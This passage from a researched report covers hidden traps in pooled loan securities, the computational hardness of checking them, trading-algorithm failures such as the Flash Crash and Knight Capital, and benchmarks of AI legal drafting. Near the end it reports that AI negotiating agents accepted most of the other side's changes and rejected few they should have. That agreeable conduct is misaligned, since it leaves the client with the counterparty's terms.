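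Arora and colleagues describe a similar test and several stronger ones, and work out how limited a seller's rigging must be to escape them all. Their hard cases have more lemon classes than the square root of *N*, which would be about 32 here, and a fainter cluster. As a rough guide, their limit on the cluster would let the bank in this example rig fewer than 20 pools with 10 lemons each, adding about one failure to the 28 that honest pooling produces. A bank with far more loan classes, and more lemons among them, could hide a larger cluster.

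### What is proved and what is assumed

Searching for a trap is a well-known problem in computer science. Picture a graph with a dot for every loan class and every pool, and a line connecting each pool to the classes its loans come from. A rigged portfolio has a group of dots with unusually many lines between them, called a *dense subgraph*.

Finding the densest patch in an arbitrary drawing is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and P is the class of problems that are easy to solve, where "easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, for which nobody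 knows a method much faster than trying every group. The P versus NP question asks whether fast methods exist for such problems, and it was still open in early December 2026.

A proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to protect a dishonest bank. It would mean that every fast method fails on some drawings, but those might be drawings that no bank would ever produce. The ones a bank does produce, by sorting most loans at random and planting one trap, could all be easy to check. Arora and colleagues therefore make a stronger assumption, that no fast method can reliably distinguish a random sorting from one with a planted trap of the right size. This assumption would be false if P equaled NP. Cryptographers have proposed an encryption system that relies partly on a similar assumption.

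Early readers of the research often missed this distinction. Princeton CITP wrote that the buyer faces an NP-complete problem, and a commenter objected that computers solve many such problems at practical sizes. Boaz Barak, who co-wrote the research, replied that the assumption concerns the cases a seller would create. He also conceded that the team had not thoroughly studied derivatives on the market. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge*, another blog post from the time, agrees that the average case is what matters, but considers a better algorithm for this problem much more likely than a resolution of P versus NP.

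Arora and colleagues proved that the results in the table hold if the assumption is true. In the table, *n* is the average number of lemon classes that buyers expect, and the formulas are approximations for very large portfolios.

| Contract | Lemon cost if buyers had unlimited computing power | Lemon cost for real buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Loans sold directly | *n* | *n* |
| Binary CDOs | *n* × *N*/(*M*√*D*) | *n* × √(*N*/*M*) |
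| Tranched CDOs | *n* × *N*/(*MD*) | *n* × √(*N*/(*MD*)) |
| Binary CDO-squared | about 0 | *N*/4 |
| Tranched CDO-squared | about 0 | *n* × √(*N*/(*MD*)) |

The results are worst for binary contracts. When there are more loan classes than pools, real buyers of binary CDOs do worse than if they had bought the loans directly. In the binary CDO-squared, *N*/4 is almost the entire promised payment. Ordinary tranched CDOs do better because a defaulting loan can cost the holders no more than its own value. Their lemon cost is higher for real buyers than for ideal ones but still below *n*, so pooling helps buyers even when the seller cheats.

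Many contracts still have a binary feature, such as the 70% barrier in the JPMorgan note or the cash demands that followed AIG's downgrade. Arora and colleagues similarly argue that binary contracts are worth studying because even a small loss on a safe tranche can lead to a downgrade and a collapse in the tranche's price.

They also estimate how much the problem could discourage trade. In their example, sellers value a dollar of assets at 90 cents because they need cash, and a tenth of the loan classes are lemons. Buyers' distrust causes the seller a loss, measured as a share of what the portfolio would be worth without lemons. The loss is 6.2% if the seller sells the loans directly and 1% if it sells one large CDO. With many binary CDOs, the loss is 2.3% if buyers can rule out traps and 8.5% if they can't. Not selling at all would cost 9%, so sellers have little reason to trade binary CDOs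 when buyers can't rule out traps. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, but they suggest that honest sellers would also suffer, because those sellers can't show that their pools are free of traps.

### Have AI's mathematical results changed this?

In 2026, AI systems overturned one long-standing belief about hard problems and proved several others. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an AI-discovered method for deciding whether *n* true-or-false choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. The method refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed must grow exponentially with *n*. In October of that year, OpenAI's model also refuted the hypothesis.

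The refutation does not disprove the assumption about dense subgraphs. The new methods run faster than exponential time, but they still take longer than a fixed power of the input size, which is the standard for "easy". They also have no practical use yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

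Other AI results suggest that checking is hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson calls a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Neither theorem is about telling random drawings from ones with planted traps.

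The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is still a reason for caution, because much of computer science relied on it. The dense-subgraph assumption is more specialised, and Arora and colleagues stated it in almost the strongest form the algorithms of their day allowed. A better algorithm could weaken the assumption without refuting it, by shrinking the largest trap a seller can hide. But if the assumption is true, no AI system, however capable, will reliably find well-hidden traps from the published lists alone.

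### Contracts that resist tampering

A seller can rig a binary CDO because the contract counts defaults, and a small bias can push a count past its limit. An earlier version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2009) proposes two payoff rules that are harder to bias.

Under one rule, the contract pays if the number of surviving loans is odd. Even a large group of lemons barely changes the probability of payment, as long as the pool still has a reasonable number of ordinary loans. But a single additional default can change whether the contract pays, which few investors would accept. A seller who could influence the last loan to be settled would also control the outcome.

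The other rule works like a knockout tournament. The contract arranges the loans in groups of three and counts a group as sound if at least two of its loans survive. It then arranges the groups in threes and applies the same test, repeating this until one result remains. In a pool of 6,561 loans, 81 lemons would raise the chance of failure from 50% to about 84% if the contract simply counted a majority, but to no more than 66% under the tournament rule. A seller would need many more lemons to have a large effect, and buyers could detect that many once they knew which loans had defaulted. The contract could then impose a penalty.

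This protection is slight for pools of ordinary size. With 81 loans and 9 lemons, the corresponding figures are about 86% for a majority count and at most 78% for the tournament. The tournament also fails half the time even when no one has tampered with it, so it cannot replace a safe senior claim. Arora, Barak and colleagues called the designs "very preliminary" in slides for a talk on *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*.

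A simpler remedy is to take the sorting away from the seller. A commenter on the Princeton CITP post suggested letting the buyer choose the loans for each pool, or having both sides use a random number generator that either can inspect. Arora and colleagues mention random numbers from a trusted public authority. Anyone could then repeat the sorting to confirm that the bank had followed it. But they point out that real pools must often satisfy other constraints, such as limits on loans from one region, which leave the seller some discretion.

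### When the payments depend on each other

Contracts can also be hard to evaluate when nobody is hiding anything. Another commenter on the Princeton CITP post gave this example. Contract A pays $10 if a fund is worthless. Contract B pays $10 if contract A pays nothing. The fund's only asset is contract B.

If the fund is worthless, A pays and B does not, which leaves the fund worthless. If the fund is worth $10, A pays nothing and B pays $10, which leaves the fund worth $10. Both outcomes satisfy every contract, so the documents don't determine who gets the money. If B instead pays when A pays, no outcome satisfies every contract. Each contract takes one line to write, and a reviewer who looked at them separately would find nothing wrong.

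Credit default swaps create links of this kind between banks, because a swap pays one bank when another fails. After a shock, a supervisor wants to know which banks can pay their debts and how much each can pay. When banks owe each other only ordinary debts, a computer can work this out quickly, even for a large network. Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston proved in 2017 that the problem becomes PPAD-complete once banks also hold credit default swaps on each other. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method for finding it. The proof builds networks of debts and swaps whose payments add and multiply numbers, so settling the network amounts to running a computation. An approximate answer is also hard to find if the permitted error is small enough.

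In related work, the three researchers showed that such a network can have several conflicting outcomes or, when bankruptcy itself destroys value, none. A supervisor could therefore have a complete and accurate record of every contract and still be unable to tell which banks would fail. This is a more serious problem for supervision than the rigged CDO, because getting more information from the banks doesn't solve it. However, the proof concerns the hardest networks, and real ones may be much easier. The researchers also identified network structures in which the ambiguity can't arise, so regulators have a reason to care who sells swaps on whom.

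### Would anyone exploit this?

No bank is known to have hidden lemons in this way. Arora and colleagues warn that evidence would be hard to find even if it had happened, because firms' derivative trades before the crisis left no full public record. But a dishonest seller before 2008 had easier options. A seller who could keep the selection of mortgages private didn't need a trap that would work even if everything were published. In 2010 the SEC alleged that Goldman Sachs had let a hedge fund help choose the mortgages for Abacus, a CDO the fund was betting against. The buyers didn't know how the mortgages had been selected, and they lost almost $1 billion, according to the 2011 article.

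Sellers also have reputations to protect. Arora and colleagues accept that reputation can solve any lemon problem in principle, but doubt that it is dependable. They quote Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who admitted in 2008 that he had been wrong to trust banks to protect their own shareholders.

In the basic model, buyers who lose money can prove the fraud afterwards, because every loan in a lemon class defaults and the pattern becomes obvious. To prevent this, the seller needs lemons whose losses look like bad luck. Arora and colleagues consider good classes with default rates anywhere from 20% to 80% and bad classes with rates from 50% to 80%, so that half of the good classes look like bad ones even after the event. According to the slides, there seems to be no way for a buyer to prove cheating in court. The 2012 paper makes a more careful claim, which applies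 only to some versions of the model and needs a further assumption about which problems are hard. A court could also order the bank to produce its emails, which might show evidence of the fraud.

Supervisors have a similar advantage over buyers. The search is hard only for someone who doesn't know which loans are lemons, and the bank's records may identify them. With a list of the suspect classes, an examiner could almost instantly count how many fall in each pool. The bank might hide or destroy its records, but supervisors have long dealt with that kind of enforcement problem.

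A regulator could also refuse contracts that nobody can check, and put the burden of proof on the seller. The seller of the factoring contract could meet that demand by revealing the factors. Even an honest seller of 1,000 hand-sorted pools probably could not meet it, because computer scientists know of no general way to give a short proof that a drawing contains no dense subgraph. That seller would have to switch to public random sorting, or to another design that comes with evidence a supervisor can verify, such as a machine-checked proof.

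## What do trading-algorithm failures show about supervision?

A supervisor could refuse a contract that nobody can check, but stock and futures markets already run on trading programs that no supervisor has reviewed. Firms write these programs in private, change them often and use them to send orders faster than anyone can read. Official accounts of three failures between 2010 and 2014 are detailed enough to compare how quickly the damage happened with how long it took to explain.

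### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies dropped nearly 1,000 points in less than half an hour, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010). It recovered most of the loss almost as fast. Markets were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and sellers were struggling to find buyers, when an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a *future*, a standard exchange-traded derivative, and its value follows the S&P 500 share index.

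The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High volume usually means that a market can absorb a large sale, but that afternoon it didn't. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first and began selling them about ten minutes later. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) describes a feedback loop in which this extra selling raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

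For about 15 seconds after 2:45 p.m., the fast traders mostly traded contracts with each other. They traded more than 27,000, about 49% of the total, but increased their holdings by only about 200, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Total volume was therefore about 55,000 contracts, so a program that sells 9% of volume could sell another 5,000 or so, worth about $270 million, although the fast traders were absorbing almost nothing.

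At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds, because an automatic check had found that the next trades would move the price too far. E-mini prices steadied when trading resumed, and then rose. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and a few sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash. They did not settle whether the fall in the E-mini had caused the wider turmoil or resulted from it, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final findings to September 30, 147 days after the crash. Those findings identified the big sale as the start of the chain of events.

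Chilton, one of the CFTC's own commissioners, did not accept that emphasis, saying in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The press identified the seller as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, which had said in May that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). More than 1.1 million E-minis changed hands between 2:30 and 3:00, so the firm's 75,000 made up less than 7% of the trading.

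In April 2015, the US Department of Justice charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with 22 counts, including fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, he had misled others about supply and demand by using *spoofing* programs, which place large orders and cancel them before they trade. He later pleaded guilty to two counts, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

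### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its failure on August 1, 2012 began with an ordinary software installation mistake. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the fault back nine years.

Knight's router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, included a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code in place. Two years later, its programmers moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, they wrote new code to replace Power Peg and used the same switch to turn it on. A technician then installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers by mistake.

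When the market opened on August 1, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning. Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million.

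Before the opening, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails citing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, Knight's engineers searched for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on Power Peg there too. The people who knew the system best had misdiagnosed the fault, and their attempt to fix it increased the losses. They could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause.

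SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, already covered this situation. It requires brokers to run automatic checks on an order before it reaches the market. The checks must block orders that are plainly wrong in price or size, that appear to be duplicates, or that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the stray trades piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have taken effect almost at once.

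Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router failed. The previous October, a mix-up with test data had cost the firm nearly $7.5 million, and Knight had fixed little beyond that fault. More than 14 months after the event, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule. An examiner could have found the weakness without understanding Power Peg, but only by testing whether the limit could stop an order, because a list of controls doesn't show that.

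### Twelve minutes without a cause

The third case is the strongest challenge to the hope that better records will bring understanding. On October 15, 2014, the yield on the ten-year US Treasury bond, a benchmark for interest rates around the world, fell by 0.16 percentage points in about six minutes and regained most of that in the next five. Its range for the whole day was 0.37 points. The range had been wider on only three days since 1998, and there was major policy news on each of them.

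Five agencies spent nine months on U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC's *Joint Staff Report* (2015). Their staff had order and trade records from the main platforms, precise to the millisecond and with the firms identified, and compared them with 16 other days. They went through the likely suspects:

- Weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30 a.m. A surprise of that size would normally lower the yield by about 0.02 points. It fell by 0.11 in 25 minutes, but the sharpest move came more than an hour after the figures.
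- Several large trades took place that morning, but their size was not unusual, and none appeared to have directly caused the swing.
- Investors' net holdings hardly changed during the twelve minutes, so a rush to buy or sell bonds doesn't explain it.
- Some firms traded with themselves, and a burst of cancelled orders slowed the futures exchange. The staff could not tell whether either mattered.

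The investigators did find that the supply of standing orders had shrunk to about a fifth of its usual level while trading volume rose to between six and ten times normal. That explains why prices could move so far, but not what moved them. The records left out dealers' trades with their customers and the markets in swaps and interest-rate options, so a cause may lie there. There may also have been no single cause, if many programs reacted to one another's trades. The analysis was still going on five years after the report, when Harkrader and Puglia (2020) extended it to mortgage securities in *Retrospective*, a Federal Reserve note.

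The harm was small. Trading never stopped, and the platforms did not have to cancel any trades. The price also reversed without a halt, which is a reason to be cautious about the Flash Crash, when the E-mini recovered immediately after a five-second pause. One such recovery can't prove that the pause caused it.

### Halts that ask no questions

After 2010, US regulators extended automatic halts to the whole stock market. For most of the day, the price-band rule stops a large company's shares from trading more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $40, the shares cannot trade below $38. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in those shares pauses for five minutes. Separate *circuit breakers* halt trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls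 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

These rules depend only on prices, so they work the same way whether the cause is a faulty server, a spoofer or a pandemic. But poorly chosen thresholds can do harm. China introduced a market-wide halt at the start of 2016 and withdrew it within a week, after it closed the market early on two days. In the US on August 24, 2015, many exchange-traded funds fell far below the value of the shares they held, and Encyclopedia.pub calls the post-2010 rules inadequate to protect investors that day. Halts contributed to this, because traders can't easily value a fund when some of the shares it holds have stopped trading.

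### The audit trail

Regulators also wanted to explain the next crash faster. Twenty days after the Flash Crash, the SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that tracks every order in US shares and options from when a broker receives it until it trades or is cancelled. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports that the SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and that the exchanges declared the system fully implemented in July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash. Katten, a law firm, still called it incomplete after a court ruling in 2025 and put the cost of building it at more than $500 million.

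The SEC had expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and their 2026 budget, after cuts, was about $156 million. One reason is that the markets generated many more records than expected. The 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion a year, and the system took in 154 trillion in 2024.

Who should pay for the database is still unsettled. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding scheme but left the database running (Sidley, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the database and pay for it with money from Congress. The plan would cut annual costs by more than $100 million, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Comments are due by January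 25, 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026), and the SEC has given no date for a final rule.

Even a finished audit trail would leave gaps in all the cases above except Knight's. It covers shares and options, so it would contain neither the E-mini sale of 2010 nor the Treasury trades of 2014. The CFTC has its own records of futures trading, but investigators would have to match the two sets. The SEC's proposal would let most firms' clocks differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds. In 2014, Treasury bonds and Treasury futures followed each other's prices within about 5 milliseconds, and clocks that loose could not show which of two such markets moved first. In January 2026 the SEC also dropped the requirement to collect customers' names, citing privacy, so investigators must request them separately. The audit trail is still US regulators' only record of individual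 orders across all stock and options markets. They use it to look for spoofing, and it helps them reconstruct events and punish offenders, but it doesn't stop a crash.

### When the traders are AI systems

The programs in these cases followed rules people had written, and an engineer with the source code could eventually explain them. That may not be possible for systems that learn their own strategies. At a May 2026 conference panel, recorded in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the finance professor Thierry Foucault described experiments in which learning algorithms set the price of an asset. His team could easily describe the algorithms' behavior but found it very difficult to predict or explain. On the same panel, the investor Paul Kedrosky reported a simulation in which AI traders began to move the whole market in step once they made up about 6% of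 it. He called the work purely experimental, and the threshold may depend heavily on how he built the model.

Writing for the International Monetary Fund in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) expects that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting at once to the same information. He describes this as a risk and gives no example. Kedrosky said that algorithm-driven social media had recently disrupted the share price of a company that holds stakes in private firms, but he gave no evidence that distinguished this from ordinary speculation. He also said that people are already using AI to write betting programs for prediction markets, where customers wager on future events. Large financial firms have been more hesitant, according to an opinion piece in Advisor Perspectives.

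If Adrian is right, the limits that would have saved Knight would help less, because each firm could stay within its own capital limit while all of them sold together. A market-wide halt would still work because it responds to the price rather than to any one firm's orders.

### Why contracts are harder to stop

A complex contract can fail in much the same way as Knight's router. The router's Power Peg code did nothing for nine years until certain orders switched it on. Similarly, the clauses that required AIG to hand over cash cost it little until the mortgage securities it had insured began to lose value in 2007. In both cases, a limit on total exposure could have contained the loss even if nobody had understood the details.

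But a trading error shows up in public prices within minutes. The JPMorgan note has no exchange price, and a flaw in its formula might go unnoticed until the final payment is due in June 2029. Every share order must also pass through a broker's and an exchange's computers, where an automatic limit can block it. Private contracts have no equivalent checkpoint, and two firms can sign a swap without telling anyone in advance.

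The slower pace gives supervisors time, and they had several years to study mortgage securities before 2007. But they get no automatic signal to start looking, and by the time they find a problem, the contract already binds its parties. Exchanges could cancel trades after the Flash Crash because their rules allowed it. A trading halt also stops new orders from going through, but stopping the sale of a flawed contract leaves those already sold in force. AIG stopped selling its swaps in December 2005, and the ones it had already sold helped bring it down 33 months later.

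## How much contract and product design can AI do today?

Flawed contracts are hard to undo, so they need to be written and checked carefully. AI systems now share that work. Contract design covers four tasks of very different difficulty: filling in an approved template, drafting and negotiating terms, choosing a payoff for a particular client, and inventing a new kind of instrument. Outside testers have measured AI drafting in some detail, but the evidence on templates and client payoffs comes mainly from banks and software sellers describing their own systems. There is no evidence that AI has invented any instrument now in commercial use.

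### Filling in approved templates

Banks have long used ordinary software to fill in note templates. In the United States, banks fear lawsuits, so they have lawyers review the documents, and this review is the slow part. In August 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) announced an arrangement with Scissero, a legal-technology company, to speed it up. The bank's software produces the documents for a note. Scissero's system checks that they match the approved template and the trade terms agreed in advance, and Mayer Brown's lawyers draw on the result when they write their legal opinion.

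In Artificial Lawyer's *Scissero + Mayer Brown Form Partnership*, Scissero's chief executive, Mathias Strasser, said that AI looks for weaknesses in the rules the bank's software uses to assemble a document, and also checks the finished document. Conventional programs, which always give the same output for the same input, do the checks that need more certainty. They can confirm, for example, that a 70% barrier in the trade terms is 70% everywhere in the document. But a document can match its template perfectly and still be a bad contract, because an error the lawyers missed when they approved the template could end up in every note made from it.

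Mayer Brown expects the arrangement to let banks issue notes in smaller amounts and tailor them to individual sales channels. Legal costs matter more for smaller notes. Strasser says issuers of SEC-registered notes spend more than $100 million a year on legal fees. Structured Retail Products' *US December 2025 single shares gain momentum* gives a total of $153.9 billion for 2025, or an average of $3.2 million for each of that year's roughly 48,000 notes. If Strasser's figure is right, legal fees come to about $2,100 a note, or 65 cents for each $1,000 sold. That hardly matters on an average note, but on a $50,000 note it would be about 4% of the money raised, twice the gap between the price of the JPMorgan note and the bank's own estimate of its value.

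Strasser has a product to sell, and his history is a reason to be cautious about how soon any of this will happen. He founded an earlier company in 2009 to automate American note issuance from end to end and thought it would take about a year, but seventeen years later legal review was still the obstacle.

The US figures don't yet show notes getting smaller. Structured Retail Products' *Top underlyings US 2025* uses a wider count of the US market and reports almost $180 billion for 2025. Structured Retail Products' *Top underlyings US H1 2026* appears to use the same wider count, and its totals work out at an average of $3.43 million per product in the first half of 2026, up from $3.25 million a year earlier. However, a few very large notes can raise an average, and these figures end before the Mayer Brown arrangement began.

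### A test of legal work

Drafting without a template is harder, and the best public evidence on it comes from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes the Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice that Harvey released in May 2026. Each task imitates an assignment from a senior lawyer to a junior one. The AI agent receives an instruction of about 50 words and a folder of documents, some irrelevant, and must produce a finished piece of work.

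One task involves a fictional $458 million purchase of a software company. Some of the company's contracts contain *change-of-control* clauses, which give the other party rights if the company changes hands. The agent has to find those clauses in eight important contracts, judge how much each one threatens the deal, and write a memo for the buyer's board. Experts planted nine issues in the documents and wrote 57 pass-or-fail criteria for the memo. These range from simple points, such as noting that an exclusive licence would become non-exclusive, to work across the whole folder, such as adding up the total financial exposure.

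On Harvey's LAB benchmark, an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, since a missed risk could change the price of the deal or emerge after it closes. The rule is severe, because a formatting error fails the task just as a missed clause does. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) calls the benchmark the most ambitious public attempt of its kind, but points out that Harvey, which has products in this market, decided what counts as good legal work.

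### From 7% to 27%

*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), published three weeks after the launch, reported low first scores. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 7.1% of a private set of tasks at about $51 per task. Agents that checked a draft and then revised it scored 1.5 points higher on average, a large difference when the best score is 7.1%.

Two outside testers have since run their own versions on 120 private tasks from Harvey. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) gave results for 28 models in July, and 13 of them passed no task at all. The company later changed its scoring with Harvey's help. Under Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, an agent gets no credit for a task if its work contains a *material hallucination*, an error against the source documents that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Vals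 AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) has no such rule and stays closer to Harvey's original set-up. The best result in each test was as follows:

| Test, 2026 | Best model | Tasks passed | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grupen and colleagues, May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | not given |
| Artificial Analysis, July | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 93.6% |
| Vals AI, November | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |
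| Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% |

These rows don't show a single trend, because the tests and their rules differ. Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to July's winner, passes only 7.2% under Artificial Analysis' new rules and 5.0% in Vals AI's test. It is fairer to compare two versions of one model on the same test. OpenAI's models improved quickly on both tests in the two months between GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The score rose from 7.1% to 16.3% at Vals AI and from 8.6% to 15.0% at Artificial Analysis.

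Costs also fell. Gemini 4 Argon's top-scoring run on Vals AI's test cost $10.55 a task, while Muse Ember passed 25% of tasks at 12 cents a task. With only 120 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score by four percentage points, so the order of the top few models means little.

### How 96% becomes 27%

Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of Vals AI's criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks. The public version of the benchmark has about 75,000 criteria for 1,250 tasks, or 60 a task. If the private tasks are similar, and if the model missed each criterion independently of the others, then:

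- chance of passing a task = 0.963⁶⁰ = about 10%.

The actual score is higher because misses tend to cluster in the harder tasks, leaving more of the others with none. In 100 tasks of 60 criteria each, the model would miss 3.7% of 6,000 criteria, or 222. About 27 tasks have no misses, so the other 73 average roughly three each. A typical failed document therefore meets 57 of its 60 criteria.

If a firm issued 1,000 contracts of that quality without close review, about 730 would contain at least one fault that an expert would object to. A reviewer who checked 10 of the 60 points at random in a contract with three faults would miss all three 57% of the time. Fixing the faults may take minutes, but finding them means checking all 60 points, so a good draft saves the reviewer less time than its score suggests. If misses were independent, the model would have to meet about 99.8% of the criteria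 for 90% of contracts to be free of faults, which means making about one-twentieth as many mistakes.

Most of these tasks are memos and reviews rather than contracts for sale, so the example goes further than the evidence supports. Capital markets, the practice area closest to structured notes, accounts for only about five of the 120 tasks. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.7% of the criteria on those tasks, close to its average.

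The tests could also make the models look worse than they are. Vals AI uses two older AI models as judges. A judge that wrongly failed just 1% of criteria would reject 45% of perfect documents with 60 criteria each. The private set also included 17 criteria that no agent could have met, which Harvey removed before the November run. Any one of them could have made a whole task impossible to pass, so they may have affected up to 14% of the tasks in the earlier set. The leaderboards rank only AI models, so they don't show how often a junior lawyer would pass.

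Hallucinations are a separate problem, because a checklist of what a document should contain won't necessarily catch a false statement. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria in Artificial Analysis' current test, more than any of the other 14 top entries, but it made an average of 1.68 material errors per task and scored only 8.9%. Astra for Law met fewer of the criteria but made only about one such error in every 33 tasks.

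### Astra for Law

Astra for Law, the leader in that test, is a version of an existing model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes the added settings, tools and context for professional legal work. The main addition is a searchable index of American cases, statutes, regulations and court rules, spanning more than 230 million web pages, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (2026).

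OpenAI tested it on 200 legal research questions, and it answered 54% correctly, compared with 38.7% for the same model with ordinary web search. The later version that Artificial Analysis tested passed 20.8% of Harvey's tasks, compared with 15.0% for plain GPT-6.2 Astra, or about seven more tasks out of 120. Access to the law and better instructions seem to help with drafting as well as research, but the system is still far from reliable.

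At the launch in September 2026, only selected law firms could use the system. Some were also building their own tools with OpenAI's engineers. Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm, has an agreement analyser that compares a new deal with the firm's negotiating guidelines and selected past contracts, then proposes changes. Riley reports no accuracy figures for it. Lawyers can reject its suggestions, so its errors have quite different consequences from errors in a contract that nobody reads.

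### Negotiating

A contract also has to survive the other side's edits. In June 2026 Harvey added 500 tasks on contracts to its benchmark, which Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting*, illustrate with a services agreement that has already gone back and forth several times. The agent receives the latest *redline*, a copy marked with the other side's proposed changes, along with earlier versions, e-mails recording past concessions and its client's negotiating rules. It has to sort the changes into four groups:

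- accept points on which the two sides have already converged, such as a general limit on compensation;
- keep negotiating points within its authority, such as refunds for poor service;
- reject demands that are plainly unacceptable, such as a right to cancel after a single bad month;
- refer points that remain contentious to a person, such as which state's law applies.

The agent then writes a new redline and a list of open issues. The test includes whether it refers points beyond its authority to a person, which matters if a company lets it send contracts without a lawyer reading every line. Harvey tests each stage separately, so a good score would not show that an agent could run a whole negotiation. Grupen and colleagues leave that test to future work, and they gave no scores for the new tasks when they announced them.

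RedlineBench, which the AI company micro1 built with a partner called Crosby, scores models on a similar exercise. It follows three simulated software deals through four rounds of edits, using criteria written by the lawyers who took part. GPT-5.5, the best of four models from mid-2026, met 50.5% of the criteria overall but only 30.3% in the opening round. The lawyers agreed most about what mattered in that round, so differences of taste are unlikely to explain the low score.

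The models were also too agreeable. They accepted 80% to 99% of the changes the lawyers thought should be accepted, depending on the model and the round, but rejected only 6% to 50% of the changes the lawyers would have rejected. This happened even in the two deals where micro1 had given no instruction to close no matter what. A company that relied on such an agent would tend to end up with the terms the other side asked for.

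The models also made longer edits, because they often rewrote whole passages. Their edits averaged 318 to 518 characters, depending on the model, compared with 101 for the lawyers. A reader who knows the standard wording has to read a rewritten clause afresh, even if its meaning has barely changed. Newer models may do better on all of this, since micro1's figures predate the November releases.

### Choosing a payoff for a client

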